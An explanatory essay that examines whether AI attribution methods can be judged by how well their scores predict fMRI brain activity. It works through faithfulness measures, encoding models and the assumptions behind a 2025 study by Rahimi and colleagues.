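# Judging AI explanation methods by how well they predict brain activity: the test and its assumptions

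## Attribution methods, faithfulness and brain scores

An attribution method explains a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input, such as each word of a sentence or each pixel of an image, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Researchers have published dozens of these methods. Two of them, run on the same network with the same input, often disagree about which words or pixels mattered, and for a network of realistic size the right answer is seldom known. One proposal is to compare the methods by how well they predict brain activity. People read, hear or look at the same material as the network while a scanner records their brain activity, and the method whose numbers best predict the recordings ranks highest. It is less clear what ranking highest would establish, especially whether it would show that the method explains the network correctly.

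### Four methods and where they part ways

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, giving that part's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of content, such as a black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. They justify using a baseline by how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause.

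Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, tested four attribution methods against brain recordings, and these four are also a good introduction to the field. Here, f(x) is the network's output, for instance the score a language model gives to one particular next word, and xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th input word, the list of numbers into which the model first converts that word. The gradient ∇ᵢf(x) is a list of the same length. Each entry is the slope of the output with respect to one number in the embedding, meaning how fast the output changes when that number changes slightly.

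Gradient Norm adds up the sizes of these slopes, ignoring their signs:

s(xᵢ) = ‖∇ᵢf(x)‖₁

A word scores high if a tiny change to it would move the output a lot. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the embedding number it belongs to, and then takes the square root of the sum of squares to get one score per word:

s(xᵢ) = ‖∇ᵢf(x) ⊙ xᵢ‖₂

Multiplying a slope by a distance estimates a total effect, just as multiplying speed by time gives the distance travelled. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays constant from zero to xᵢ.

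Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, drops that assumption. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance:

s(xᵢ) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In practice a computer approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps. The result for a word is again a list, which Rahimi and colleagues reduce to one number by summing the absolute values.

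Erasure needs no slopes at all. It removes or masks the word, runs the network again, and records the difference:

s(xᵢ) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

These methods can disagree even on a network with one input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = min(x, 1), built from a single standard unit. The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one input, it must account for the whole difference.

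At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and Gradient Norm gives 0. Gradient × Input also gives 0, since 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Erasure takes the difference between f(2) and f(0), which is also 1.

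Researchers call this problem saturation. Once an input has pushed the output nearly as far as it will go, small changes to the input have little or no effect, so a method based only on small changes rates the input as irrelevant. This can happen on a smooth curve as well as at a sharp corner. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, gives the example of 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, where the output has risen by 0.993 and the slope has fallen to 0.034.

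A function of two inputs gives a counterexample to the conclusion that the two gradient methods are defective and the other two are sound. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and both baselines at 0.

| Function and input | Gradient Norm | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1) at x = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
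| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Erasure now gives each input a score of 1, because removing either one drops the output to 0. The scores add up to 2, although the output only rose by 1. Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and here it gives all the credit to x₁, the input that was limiting the output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare this with an older rule from economics that would give each input ½, and they concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". I think the methods also answer different questions, since Erasure measures how the output changes when a word is removed, while Gradient Norm measures how sensitive the output is to a slight change in the word.

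Integrated Gradients also depends on a baseline that the user must choose. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average-input baseline gave most features opposite signs, for the same model and input. Explanations of the same prediction routinely disagree. In one comparison they report, of six attribution methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between two such explanations was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

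### Faithful, convincing, brain-like

If methods disagree, something has to decide between them, and there are at least three different things one might want from the winner.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to produce its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers repeatedly confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who consults a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

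Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Comparing attributions with words that human annotators have marked as important does not test faithfulness either, because annotators mark the words a model ought to use, which may not be the ones it uses. Even a measurable benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when it highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would be faithful explanations.

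Biological plausibility is agreement between an explanation and brain data. Studies measure this agreement differently, so the term means little unless the measure is stated. Rahimi and colleagues measure it by how well attribution scores predict brain scans of people listening to stories.

A heat map can convince people and fit brain activity well without being faithful to the network. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by detecting snow in the background. A heat map that highlights the snow is faithful, but most people would find one that highlights the animal's face more convincing. A person sorting the same photographs presumably attends to the animal, so the map of the face might well fit that person's brain activity better too, even though it is wrong about the network.

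### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

The usual test of faithfulness removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is right, the change should be large. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the formulas for two common versions. Let s be the probability the model assigns to its prediction, and R the set of top-ranked words.

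comprehensiveness = s(all words) − s(all words except R)

sufficiency = s(all words) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model needed those words. Low sufficiency is good, because those words were enough by themselves.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. Suppose a film review comes down to three words, "dull", "not" and "recommended", and a model rates it negative with probability 0.95. That probability is 0.80 for "dull" alone, 0.20 for "recommended" alone, 0.95 for "not recommended", and 0.80 for "dull" with "not". One explanation ranks "dull" highest and another ranks "recommended" highest. Sufficiency favors the first, because keeping only "dull" lowers the probability by 0.15, while keeping only "recommended" lowers it by 0.75. Comprehensiveness favors the second, because removing "dull" changes nothing, while removing "recommended"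 lowers the probability by 0.15.

A third measure, infidelity, treats the attributions as a forecast. For a random change I to the input, the attribution list φ forecasts that the output will move by φ·I, and infidelity is the average squared error of that forecast:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation ranks higher.

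A more basic worry about removal is that it produces inputs unlike anything in the model's training data, such as a sentence without its key words or a photograph with grey holes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the output might drop for that reason alone. One remedy is to retrain the network on the damaged inputs before testing it, but this takes a lot of computation and means testing a different network from the one that needed explaining.

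Removing part of an input also requires replacing it with something. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) relays the objection that the test favours any attribution method that uses the same filler internally. Erasure is an obvious candidate for this bias, since its scores are themselves the results of a removal test. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that methods spread their scores differently, so a test that removes words in proportion to their scores takes away more information under one method than under another, and may penalise a method for that.

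In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar inputs distorts perturbation tests. They set the weights of an image network by hand so that it counted pixels of certain colours and they knew exactly which pixels mattered. They then ranked attribution methods by this known answer and by each of three standard perturbation tests. When they made the network behave erratically on unfamiliar colours, as trained networks tend to do on unfamiliar inputs, the rank correlations between the tests and the known answer were 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65, so the worst test was close to useless and the best was decent. Without the erratic behaviour, the correlations rose to 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81. These were small image networks, and the figures may not carry over to language models.

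Faithfulness scores also don't track how useful explanations are. Colin and colleagues had 1,150 people study an image classifier's decisions, some with explanations and some without, and then predict its decisions on new images. None of the faithfulness measures they examined appeared to predict which methods would help. This doesn't necessarily mean the measures are flawed, because a faithful explanation can be too intricate for anyone to use. But it leaves the field without an outside check, which is part of the appeal of brain data.

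### From a brain scan to a brain score

Most of the relevant brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. The scanner tracks oxygen in the blood, which rises where nerve cells have been active. It divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain a great many cells, and takes one reading per voxel every second or two (every 1.5 seconds in the recordings that Rahimi and colleagues used). The blood response peaks roughly five or six seconds after the event that caused it. One seven-minute story in those recordings has 957 words and 282 scans, or between three and four words per scan, so the slow blood response makes each reading a blend of the effects of a dozen words or more.

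An encoding model is a regression that predicts these readings from features of the stimulus. The features can be almost anything a researcher can write down as numbers. In a film experiment, *Visual-Semantic Tuning across the Cortex Shifts between Tasks* used 1,705 features for the things and actions on screen and another 6,555 for motion. For a story, each word gets a list of features, and Rahimi and colleagues add up the lists for all the words within each scan to get one list per scan.

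The next step accounts for the slow blood response. The researcher places the features from earlier scans alongside those from the current scan, and the regression estimates how much weight to give each delay. Rahimi and colleagues use the current scan and the five before it, which reaches back 7.5 seconds.

Now there is a table X with one row per scan and one column per feature and delay, and a column y with the readings of one voxel. The regression looks for weights w such that Xw comes close to y. Ordinary regression runs into trouble here because there are so many columns. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has 768 activations per word in each layer, and with six time points that makes 4,608 weights for a story with 282 scans. With that much freedom the regression can match the scans it was fitted to perfectly and still fail on new ones. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large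 weights:

ŵ = the w that minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

which has the solution

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is now the identity matrix. With λ at 0 this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The researcher tries a range of values for λ on the training data and keeps the one that predicts best. *Stacked regressions and structured variance partitioning for interpretable brain maps* describes this combination of a linear model and a ridge penalty as common practice, with a separate model for every voxel.

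The model then has to predict scans that were not used to fit it. Rahimi and colleagues divide each story into five continuous stretches, fit the model on four, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every stretch. Continuous stretches matter because neighbouring scans resemble each other, so with a random split almost every test scan would have a very similar scan in the training data.

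The brain score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual readings on those unused stretches. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and around 0 if the features don't help predict the readings.

Brain scores are usually small, in large part because movement, heartbeats and wandering attention add noise that no feature of the story could predict. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score possible given that noise. Rahimi and colleagues calculate it by correlating each listener's readings with the average readings of the group that heard the same story. They reason that whatever listeners share must come from the story. They include the listener in the group average, which raises the ceiling a little and makes scores given as a percentage of it more conservative.

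Suppose a voxel has a brain score of 0.12 and a ceiling of 0.20. The model then reaches 0.12 / 0.20 = 60% of the ceiling. That figure is fair but easy to misread, because the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation. Squaring both numbers gives 0.0144 / 0.04 = 0.36, so the model explains 36% of the variance it could have explained and 1.4% of the total variance recorded in that voxel.

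*The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) gives a modest interpretation of a good score. If the features predict activity in some part of the brain, one may conclude that some of the information in the features is also present there. The score does not show which information that is.

### Predicting the brain from explanations

For years, researchers have usually filled the table X with a model's activations, the numbers inside its layers as it processes the text. A high brain score then suggests that the model and the brain region carry some of the same information about the words.

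Rahimi and colleagues use explanations of a language model's predictions to predict brain activity. They slide a ten-word window along the story and, at each position, compute how much each word in the window contributed to the model's score for the word that actually came next. Each word appears in ten windows, so it gets ten numbers, compared with 768 for GPT-2's activations. These numbers measure how much the word influenced the model's predictions and don't directly represent its meaning. Researchers can also do this one layer at a time with layer conductance, a method related to Integrated Gradients that measures how much of a word's contribution passes through a given layer.

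Activations are read directly from the model, so only a programming error can make them wrong. Attributions are calculated from the model by a method that may itself be inaccurate. With the model, story and listeners held fixed, four methods produce four different tables of attributions and four different brain scores, so the methods can be ranked by score. A low score is ambiguous, however, because the attributions may misrepresent the model, or they may be accurate and the brain may work differently from the model.

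## The argument for judging explanations by the brain

Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial intelligence vs. neuroscience*, proposed using primate brains and behaviour to check explanations of neural networks. The proposal comes near the end of a three-page comment that is mostly about how AI researchers and neuroscientists mean different things when they call a network interpretable.

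When AI researchers call a network interpretable, they mean that they can tell how its parts contribute to its output. Neuroscientists mean that the parts correspond to something in the brain, such as a particular visual area or the feedback that later areas send to earlier ones. A network can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, researchers might know how every layer of an image classifier affects its output, but a neuroscientist would still have no use for the layers that match no brain area. The neuroscientific standard also varies with the experiment, since a model meant to predict fMRI voxels doesn't need parts that match single neurons.

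Kar and colleagues think each field can pursue its own kind of interpretability independently, but they suggest one way neuroscience could help. AI researchers have no ground truth for what a good explanation is, so they could compare the output of attribution methods with explanations derived from primates. For example, an experimenter could hide random parts of a photograph and note which visible parts let a person name the object or make a monkey's neurons fire. An attribution method would do well if its heat map for the network highlighted the same parts.

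Proponents think explanations of a network might predict a monkey's brain activity because the best models increasingly make the same errors as humans, which makes some similarity in mechanism a reasonable guess. They say they aren't calling the brain an optimal system that AI should mimic, but the test still needs the network to resemble the brain already. Other things being equal, they expect methods that give more brain-like interpretations to be more promising. Read literally, this makes brain data a tiebreaker between methods that are otherwise equally good.

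### Do similar errors mean similar processing?

Faithfulness tests already rely on a premise much like this one. Jacovi and Goldberg found three unstated assumptions behind such tests. One, which they call the model assumption, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Kar and colleagues apply a weaker version of this assumption to a model and a primate.

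The model assumption isn't true in general. One program can sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighbouring names, and another by splitting the list in half, sorting each half and merging them. The two programs always produce the same output by different procedures. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared procedure than shared correct answers are, because there are usually many ways to be wrong, but they are still indirect.

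For vision, newer evidence goes against the inference. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, accept that image networks' errors became more human-like as the networks improved. They also examined how well the networks' activations predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. The fit improved with accuracy until networks correctly labelled about 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. The best networks at that point explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks did worse. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, fits the neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

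Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared heat maps. People playing an online game highlighted the parts of photographs that matter for recognising the object, and the researchers correlated these maps with gradient-based attribution maps of the networks. The best-matching network captured about half the variance in the human maps. Agreement fell steeply in more accurate networks, whose maps often highlighted backgrounds and watermarks. The researchers conclude that these networks recognise objects differently from people.

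That conclusion assumes that the attribution maps are faithful. Kar and colleagues assume instead that the network resembles a primate, so they would count the same mismatch against the attribution method. A mismatch between the two maps isn't enough to determine which assumption is right. The result for neurons is stronger evidence of a real difference because it uses activations, which don't depend on any attribution method.

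The resemblance between a network and the brain also depends on how the network was trained. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to have attribution maps like the human ones, the networks' activations fitted the monkey neurons better. So a test that assumes resemblance may work for one network but mislead about another that is equally accurate.

### Brain alignment as an objective criterion

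Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri (2025) went further than Kar and colleagues. In *Explanations of Deep Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, an early version of their paper on the four attribution methods, they proposed brain alignment as an "objective evaluation criterion for explanations", although a later version claims less.

Proponents of judging explanations by the brain divide existing evaluations into algorithmic tests, such as faithfulness measures, and tests with people. They mostly criticize the tests with people. Participants may approve of an explanation because it fits what they already believe, or an explanation may reveal the model's answer, so that participants can predict it without understanding the model. These tests also require controlled experiments and trained participants.

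On this reading, brain alignment would replace user studies, not faithfulness tests. But Rahimi and colleagues also say it evaluates the "validity" of attribution methods and measures "explanation quality", and a reader could easily take either term to mean faithfulness.

One of the claimed advantages is that the recordings come from a natural setting, since listening to a story in a scanner is fairly close to ordinary listening. That makes the setting natural for understanding stories, but the listeners never saw an explanation, so the recordings provide little evidence about how a doctor or a judge would use an attribution.

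Another advantage is that researchers can reuse the recordings. The 147 listeners' scans came from an existing collection, and testing a new attribution method on them takes only computation. This saves money, although studies with people can also be cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $50 per attribution method for each task. Reuse also lets developers tune their methods to a fixed set of recordings, which is a drawback.

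Rahimi and colleagues also stress that a brain score is free of subjective judgement. Nobody rates the explanations, so a heat map doesn't score higher for looking attractive. But researchers still choose the brain regions, the delays and how to turn attributions into table columns. More importantly, a listener's brain responds to what matters to the listener, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human annotations applies to brain scans too.

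Finally, Rahimi and colleagues predict that explanations closer to brain activity may also be easier for users to understand, because they reflect the mental processes people use in the task.

### What studies with people have measured

Colin and colleagues' study avoids both biases that Rahimi and colleagues criticize. Participants saw explanations only while learning, so an explanation couldn't reveal the answer during the test. Their score depended on predicting the network's decisions, so it made no difference whether they liked the explanation. Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing participants' accuracy after learning with explanations by accuracy after learning without them, so a ratio above 1 means the explanations improved accuracy.

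In the three tasks, one network told huskies from wolves mainly by the background, another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused two kinds of fox. Occlusion in the table below is the image version of Erasure, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse heat map from one of the network's late layers. The irrelevant map marks eye-catching parts of the picture and does not depend on the network.

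| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Plain gradients were nearly useless for the huskies and among the best explanations for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a heat map shows where to look but not what to look for, which is little help when both animals have ears that differ in shape. No single ranking of methods, whether from brain data or anything else, could match both the husky and the leaf results.

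Some of the methods that helped least with huskies and leaves had some of the highest faithfulness scores. Flawed faithfulness measures could explain this, but a newer experiment suggests that they aren't the only reason. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a study in which 200 people predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The researchers built the task themselves, so they knew the right explanations and didn't need a faithfulness measure. Even so, some differences in correctness had no effect on people's predictions.

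Testing what people learned from an explanation is more informative than asking what they think of it. Shymanski, Brue and Sen argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) that almost any explanation makes users more satisfied than none, whatever its quality. This supports Rahimi and colleagues' concern about subjective judgement.

The largest collection of such judgements is PASTA, which Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2026). It holds about 633,000 ratings by 24 annotators, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. The annotators answered six questions. Four were about whether the explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class themselves, whether they could trust it, whether it was easy to understand and whether people of other ages and cultures would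 understand it. The other two were about how much the explanation changed when the image was altered.

PASTA therefore mostly measures how plausible explanations seem to people. Its question about understanding measures how easy an explanation seems to understand, since the annotators never had to predict anything. Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the ratings so that other researchers could score new explanations without more annotators, much as Rahimi and colleagues hope to reuse brain scans. The best version's rank correlation with the most common human rating was 0.50 for the question about matching one's own explanation. For ease of understanding, which the network was also trained to predict, the correlation was only 0.25, while individual annotators reached 0.72.

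Kazmierczak and colleagues then used the predicted ratings to choose the highest-rated explanation for each image, but average faithfulness rose only from 0.058 to 0.063 on their measure. They also adjusted an attribution method to maximise a weighted mix of the predicted rating and the classifier's output. When all the weight was on the rating, the heat maps began to mark spurious regions and omit others, and the researchers warn that such a method ignores what the model does. A method tuned only to raise its brain score could go wrong in the same way.

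Nobody appears to have tested whether explanations that fit brain activity better are easier to understand. Rahimi and colleagues leave the comparison with behavioural tests to future work. *XAI2Brain*, a June 2026 review of explainability and brain–AI alignment, still described testing of human-centred explanations across different groups of users as limited.

*Improved Explanatory Efficacy on Human Affect and Workload through Interactive Process* (2019) describes an older experiment that recorded electrical activity from people's scalps while they received explanations, and used it to predict whether they would rate an explanation low, middling or high. That experiment measured people's reactions to explanations, whereas Rahimi and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation resembles the brain activity of someone who is listening to the story and has never seen the explanation.

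The table above allows a rough comparison of the two studies. In the 2025 experiment by Rahimi and colleagues, Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input predicted brain activity better than Integrated Gradients and Erasure did. For huskies and wolves, the closest equivalents of the first two methods were less useful than those of the last two, and for leaves there was no clear pattern. This is weak evidence, because one study used images and the other used stories.

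In a proper test, researchers would rank the same attribution methods by brain score and by how well people predict the model's next word after studying its explanations, using the same language model and texts for both rankings. Four methods would be too few, because two unrelated rankings of four would agree completely one time in 24. A set of 20, as in PASTA, would be much more convincing.

### Five assumptions

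Suppose an attribution method gets the highest brain score. We need some of the following assumptions to conclude that its explanations are biologically plausible or that they are faithful.

1. The model and the brain process the stimulus alike in the relevant respect.
2. The brain has a counterpart to the explanation, and the recording picks it up.
3. The score reflects that counterpart and not a confound.
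4. Differences in score between methods come from what the methods capture and not from the format of their output.
5. A brain-like explanation is more likely to be faithful.

Claiming that an explanation is biologically plausible, meaning here that it agrees with what the brain does with the stimulus, requires assumptions 2 and 3. Ranking several methods by plausibility also requires assumption 4. Plausibility doesn't require assumption 1, because an inaccurate explanation of a model very unlike the brain can still agree with the brain. Assumptions 1 and 5 matter only for concluding that the explanation is faithful, which requires all five.

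Rahimi and colleagues state assumption 2 as a condition. They expect attributions to predict brain activity *if* the brain weighs earlier words in a way similar to a language model. The brain may not do this, since a listener can follow a story without computing anything like the effect of each earlier word on the next one. Even if the brain does compute such weights, fMRI may be too slow to pick them up.

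Speaking rate shows how assumption 3 can fail. Attributions summed over a scan tend to be larger when the speaker talks faster. If a hearing area also responds more to faster speech, the attributions will predict its activity even if they are wrong about every word.

Assumption 4 can fail because a linear regression is sensitive to the spacing between scores, not just their order. Suppose one method scores five words 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Both methods rank the words identically, so a faithfulness test that removes the top-ranked words gives both the same result. But if the brain's response rises in equal steps from the first word to the fifth, its correlation with the first method's scores is 1 and with the second's is 0.76.

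Brain scores may also miss real differences. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) cites findings that vision models which differ in many ways get similar brain-alignment scores, and asks whether the usual measures can separate more brain-like models from less brain-like ones. If they can't do this for whole models, small differences between attribution methods on one model deserve little weight.

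The phrase "in the relevant respect" makes assumption 1 weaker than it may sound. For attributions, the assumption requires only that the model and the brain rely on the same words or pixels to a similar degree. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points to work suggesting that artificial networks store information in a denser and more tangled form than brains do, but both could still rely on the same words. Similar activations don't establish assumption 1, because a network may identify a wolf from the snow around it while a person identifies it from its face.

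Assumption 5 depends heavily on assumption 1, and a little probability shows how. A high brain score changes the odds that a method is faithful as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(high score | faithful) / P(high score | unfaithful)

A high score supports faithfulness only if a faithful method is more likely to get one than an unfaithful method. Suppose a method is as likely to be faithful as not. If the model relies on the same words as the brain, a faithful method might have a 60% chance of a high score and an unfaithful one 20%. A high score then raises the probability that the method is faithful from 50% to 75%. If the model relies on different words, the chances might be reversed, because an unfaithful method gets a high score when its errors happen to look human. The same score then lowers the probability to 25%. For someone who considers both situations equally likely, the two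 effects cancel and the probability stays at 50%.

Rahimi and colleagues treat the fit between attributions and brain activity as evidence that language models and brains weigh earlier words in a similar way, which assumes that the attributions describe the model correctly. They also propose using the fit to evaluate the attributions, but this tests faithfulness only if the model and the brain are already similar. The brain score alone can't establish both that the attributions are correct and that the model resembles the brain. At least one of these claims needs independent evidence, such as an experiment on whether the model and human listeners rely on the same words, or a test on a model for which researchers already know the correct attributions.

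## Four attribution methods scored against 147 listeners

The idea of predicting brain activity from attributions came a few years before the idea of ranking attribution methods by how well they predict it. In *Explaining neural activity in human listeners with deep learning*, Russo, Ciarlo and colleagues (2022) reanalysed fMRI recordings of 27 Italians who had listened to a 12-minute story, once normally and once with the audio reversed. They used GePpeTto, an Italian version of GPT-2, to calculate two measures from the story's text.

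One was surprisal, which measures how badly the model predicted each word:

surprisal = −log₁₀ P(word | preceding text)

Surprisal is 0 for a word to which the model assigned a probability of 1, and 3 for a word to which it assigned a probability of one in a thousand. The other measure was the Gradient × Input score, which the paper calls saliency. Dividing these scores by their sum gave each earlier word a share of the total.

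Russo and colleagues gave the model between 15 seconds (about 45 words) and 90 seconds (about 255 words) of preceding text, in steps of 15 seconds. They then divided the brain into 1,000 regions and looked for those whose activity followed a measure more closely when the story played forwards than backwards. Reversed speech is acoustically similar to normal speech but has no meaning, so the comparison removes much of the brain's response to sound alone.

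Surprisal explained activity in 144 regions for at least one context length, and in 40 regions for all six. Saliency explained nothing at 15, 30 or 45 seconds. At 60, 75 and 90 seconds it reached significance in 17 regions altogether, 12 of them at only one length. Its strongest effects were in the left superior and middle temporal gyri, where surprisal's effects were also strongest.

Russo and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain weighs earlier words much as GPT-2 does, but only over stretches of speech long enough to make the weighing worthwhile. The evidence for this is thin. They corrected for multiple tests across the 1,000 regions but not across the six context lengths. GePpeTto's predictions also don't seem to have improved with longer contexts, since average surprisal rose slightly, from 3.69 with 30 seconds of text to 3.99 with 90. It would be odd if its weighting of earlier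 words became brain-like only once extra words had stopped improving its predictions. Still, a shortage of data can't explain the failure at short lengths, because the short contexts left more scans to analyse (683 at 15 seconds, against 608 at 90).

### Ten scores for every word

Rahimi and colleagues tested four methods instead of one, on more listeners and with far less context. They took three datasets from Narratives, a public collection of fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. The last column of the table is calculated from the word counts and durations.

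| Dataset | Listeners | Duration | Words | Time taken by ten words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pie Man | 86 | 7:02 | 957 | 4.4 s |
| Shapes | 58 | 6:45 | 910 | 4.5 s |
| Slumlord | 18 | 15:03 | 2,715 | 3.3 s |
| Reach for the Stars | the same 18 | 13:45 | 2,629 | 3.1 s |

That makes 162 recordings. Rahimi and colleagues excluded the noisy ones and kept 150, from 147 people, three of whom took part in more than one dataset. They ran the stories through three language models that are small by current standards: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Phi-2 (2.7 billion) and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

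For the attributions, each model receives only ten words at a time. The early version of the paper justifies this length with evidence that researchers can decode an upcoming word from brain activity up to a second before the listener hears it, and it equates ten words with about one second of speech. In these stories, ten words take three to four and a half seconds. The calculation works just as well with this longer window, but the reason given for the window doesn't fit its actual length.

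Suppose a story contains the sentence "My grandmother kept a small red boat tied up behind the house, and every summer we rowed it across the lake to buy bread." When "house" enters the window as its last word, the window holds "kept a small red boat tied up behind the house" and the next word is "and". The attribution method scores how much "house" contributed to the model's output for "and". The window then moves along by one word, so "house" is ninth, and its new score is for its contribution to "every". This continues until "house" is the first word in the window and the next word is "to". By then "house" has ten scores, one for each position and each for a different predicted word.

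Each word is scored ten times so that the effect of its position can be separated from the effect of the word itself. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) uses the same sliding window for this reason. Some kinds of word tend to come at the start of a sentence, so in ordinary text a difference between positions may really be a difference between words. The sliding window avoids this by moving every word through every position. The paper studies layer conductance, not the four methods, but one of its results is a reason for caution with such scores. The average score at each position was almost the same for eight normal texts and one scrambled text, with correlations above 0.99. A good part of the difference among the ten scores therefore comes from the model rather than the story.

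### From a word to a row of the regression

The scanner takes one reading every 1.5 seconds, so the ten scores for "house" have to share a scan with those of its neighbours. Suppose the narrator says "behind the house" within a single scan, and one of the attribution methods gives these (invented) scores:

| Word | As 10th word | As 9th word | … | As 1st word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| behind | 3.1 | 1.2 | … | 0.4 |
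| the | 2.0 | 0.9 | … | 0.2 |
| house | 4.0 | 2.1 | … | 0.7 |
| Sum for the scan | 9.1 | 4.2 | … | 1.3 |

Only the bottom line, with the scan's ten sums, goes into the regression. Rahimi and colleagues add the ten sums from each of the six preceding scans, for a total of 70 numbers per row. The blood response to "house" peaks five or six seconds after the word, which is three or four scans later. In the rows for those later scans, the sums that include "house" are in the columns for a delay of three or four scans. If a voxel responds to "house", those columns should get large weights.

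Ridge regression then finds the 70 weights that best predict one voxel's readings from such rows. For Pie Man, the weights are fitted on four of the story's five stretches, roughly 225 scans, and used to predict the voxel's readings in the fifth. The procedure is repeated for every voxel, listener, language model and attribution method.

A brain score depends on these steps as well as on the features. In *LITcoder*, a paper describing a software library for building encoding models, Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) measured how much several of the steps matter. They used GPT-2's activations and three collections of recordings, one of them Narratives. Summing the features within each scan gave scores similar to averaging them, while keeping only the last word in each scan gave consistently lower scores. Adding delayed copies of the features raised the score for delays of up to 9 to 12 seconds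 in two of the collections and somewhat less in Narratives. Longer delays helped little or lowered the score. Splitting the scans at random produced much higher scores than splitting them into continuous stretches.

By these standards, Rahimi and colleagues' pipeline is sensible. However, Binhuraib and colleagues found that dropping the scans at the boundaries between stretches lowers the score a little further, and there is an added reason to drop them when testing attributions. The ten attribution scores for "house" depend on the nine words before it and the ten words after it, so a row just inside the test stretch shares text with rows in the training data. This overlap could raise the scores of all four methods, though there's no obvious reason it would favour any one of them.

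### The ranking

Gradient Norm and Gradient × Input predicted brain activity better than Integrated Gradients and Erasure. Scores were highest in primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound, where they reached about 60% of the noise ceiling. Rahimi and colleagues also report that the attributions explain some activity that acoustic features and word rate do not.

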